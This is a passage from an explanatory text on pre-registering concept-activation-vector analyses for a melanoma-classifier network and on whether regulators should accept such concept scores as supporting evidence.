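Writing down the analysis before computing any scores limits the choices that a developer can make after seeing them. For a melanoma classifier, a protocol might look like this (the numbers are only illustrative, and no regulator has set them):

| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Networks | The version for sale and four retrained copies |
| Concepts | Six clinical signs, three confounders and three negative controls |
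| Probe images | Examples from two hospitals, with regular streaks as the negatives for irregular ones |
| Layers | Ten named layers, each with a non-linear step after it |
| CAVs | The method, the number of CAVs and the number of images for each |
| Rule for a clinical sign | A mean score of at least 0.7 at eight or more layers, in the version for sale and at least three copies |
| Conflicting layers | No claim about the concept |
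| Rule for a confounder | An editing test on 150 photographs, whatever the score |
| Reporting | All 600 scores, with the null scores |

The retrained copies would reveal scores that reverse with retraining. The layer rule excludes layers where a single CAV can only give a score of 0 or 1. Fixing the number of images per CAV stops the developer from making a score more extreme by adding images.

Developers can still explore, preferably on a different network. Nicolson and colleagues changed their probe images twice after seeing early results for melanoma. That was reasonable in research, but a company that did the same during validation should report the results of every version.

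A protocol prevents selective reporting, but it can't correct a CAV that represents the wrong concept.

### Whether to admit concept scores as supporting evidence

Supporters of concept scores can point out that external testing can also miss problems. If two hospitals place rulers beside suspicious lesions, a network that relies on rulers will do well at both. A test of the concept "ruler" might reveal this reliance before a hospital that doesn't use rulers buys the system. Concept scores also don't require new patients, and they can cover confounders that are hard to edit into an image.

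The main objection is that nobody has established how often these scores correctly indicate faults in clinical networks. In tests with planted artifacts, the scores for ordinary concepts did not reveal a fault that the analyst hadn't named. A favourable score could therefore reassure a reviewer even though a fault is no less likely.

The FDA lets companies seek advance approval for planned changes to a device, such as software updates, so that they don't have to make a new submission for each one. But if a change involves retraining the model, the company would still have to repeat the concept analysis.

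These objections are stronger when a score is used as reassurance than when it is used as a warning, because false reassurance could leave a dangerous fault in place, while a false warning about rulers only leads the developer to run an unnecessary editing experiment. A reviewer could reasonably accept concept scores in a risk assessment as grounds for further tests, but not as a replacement for any test of technical or clinical performance.
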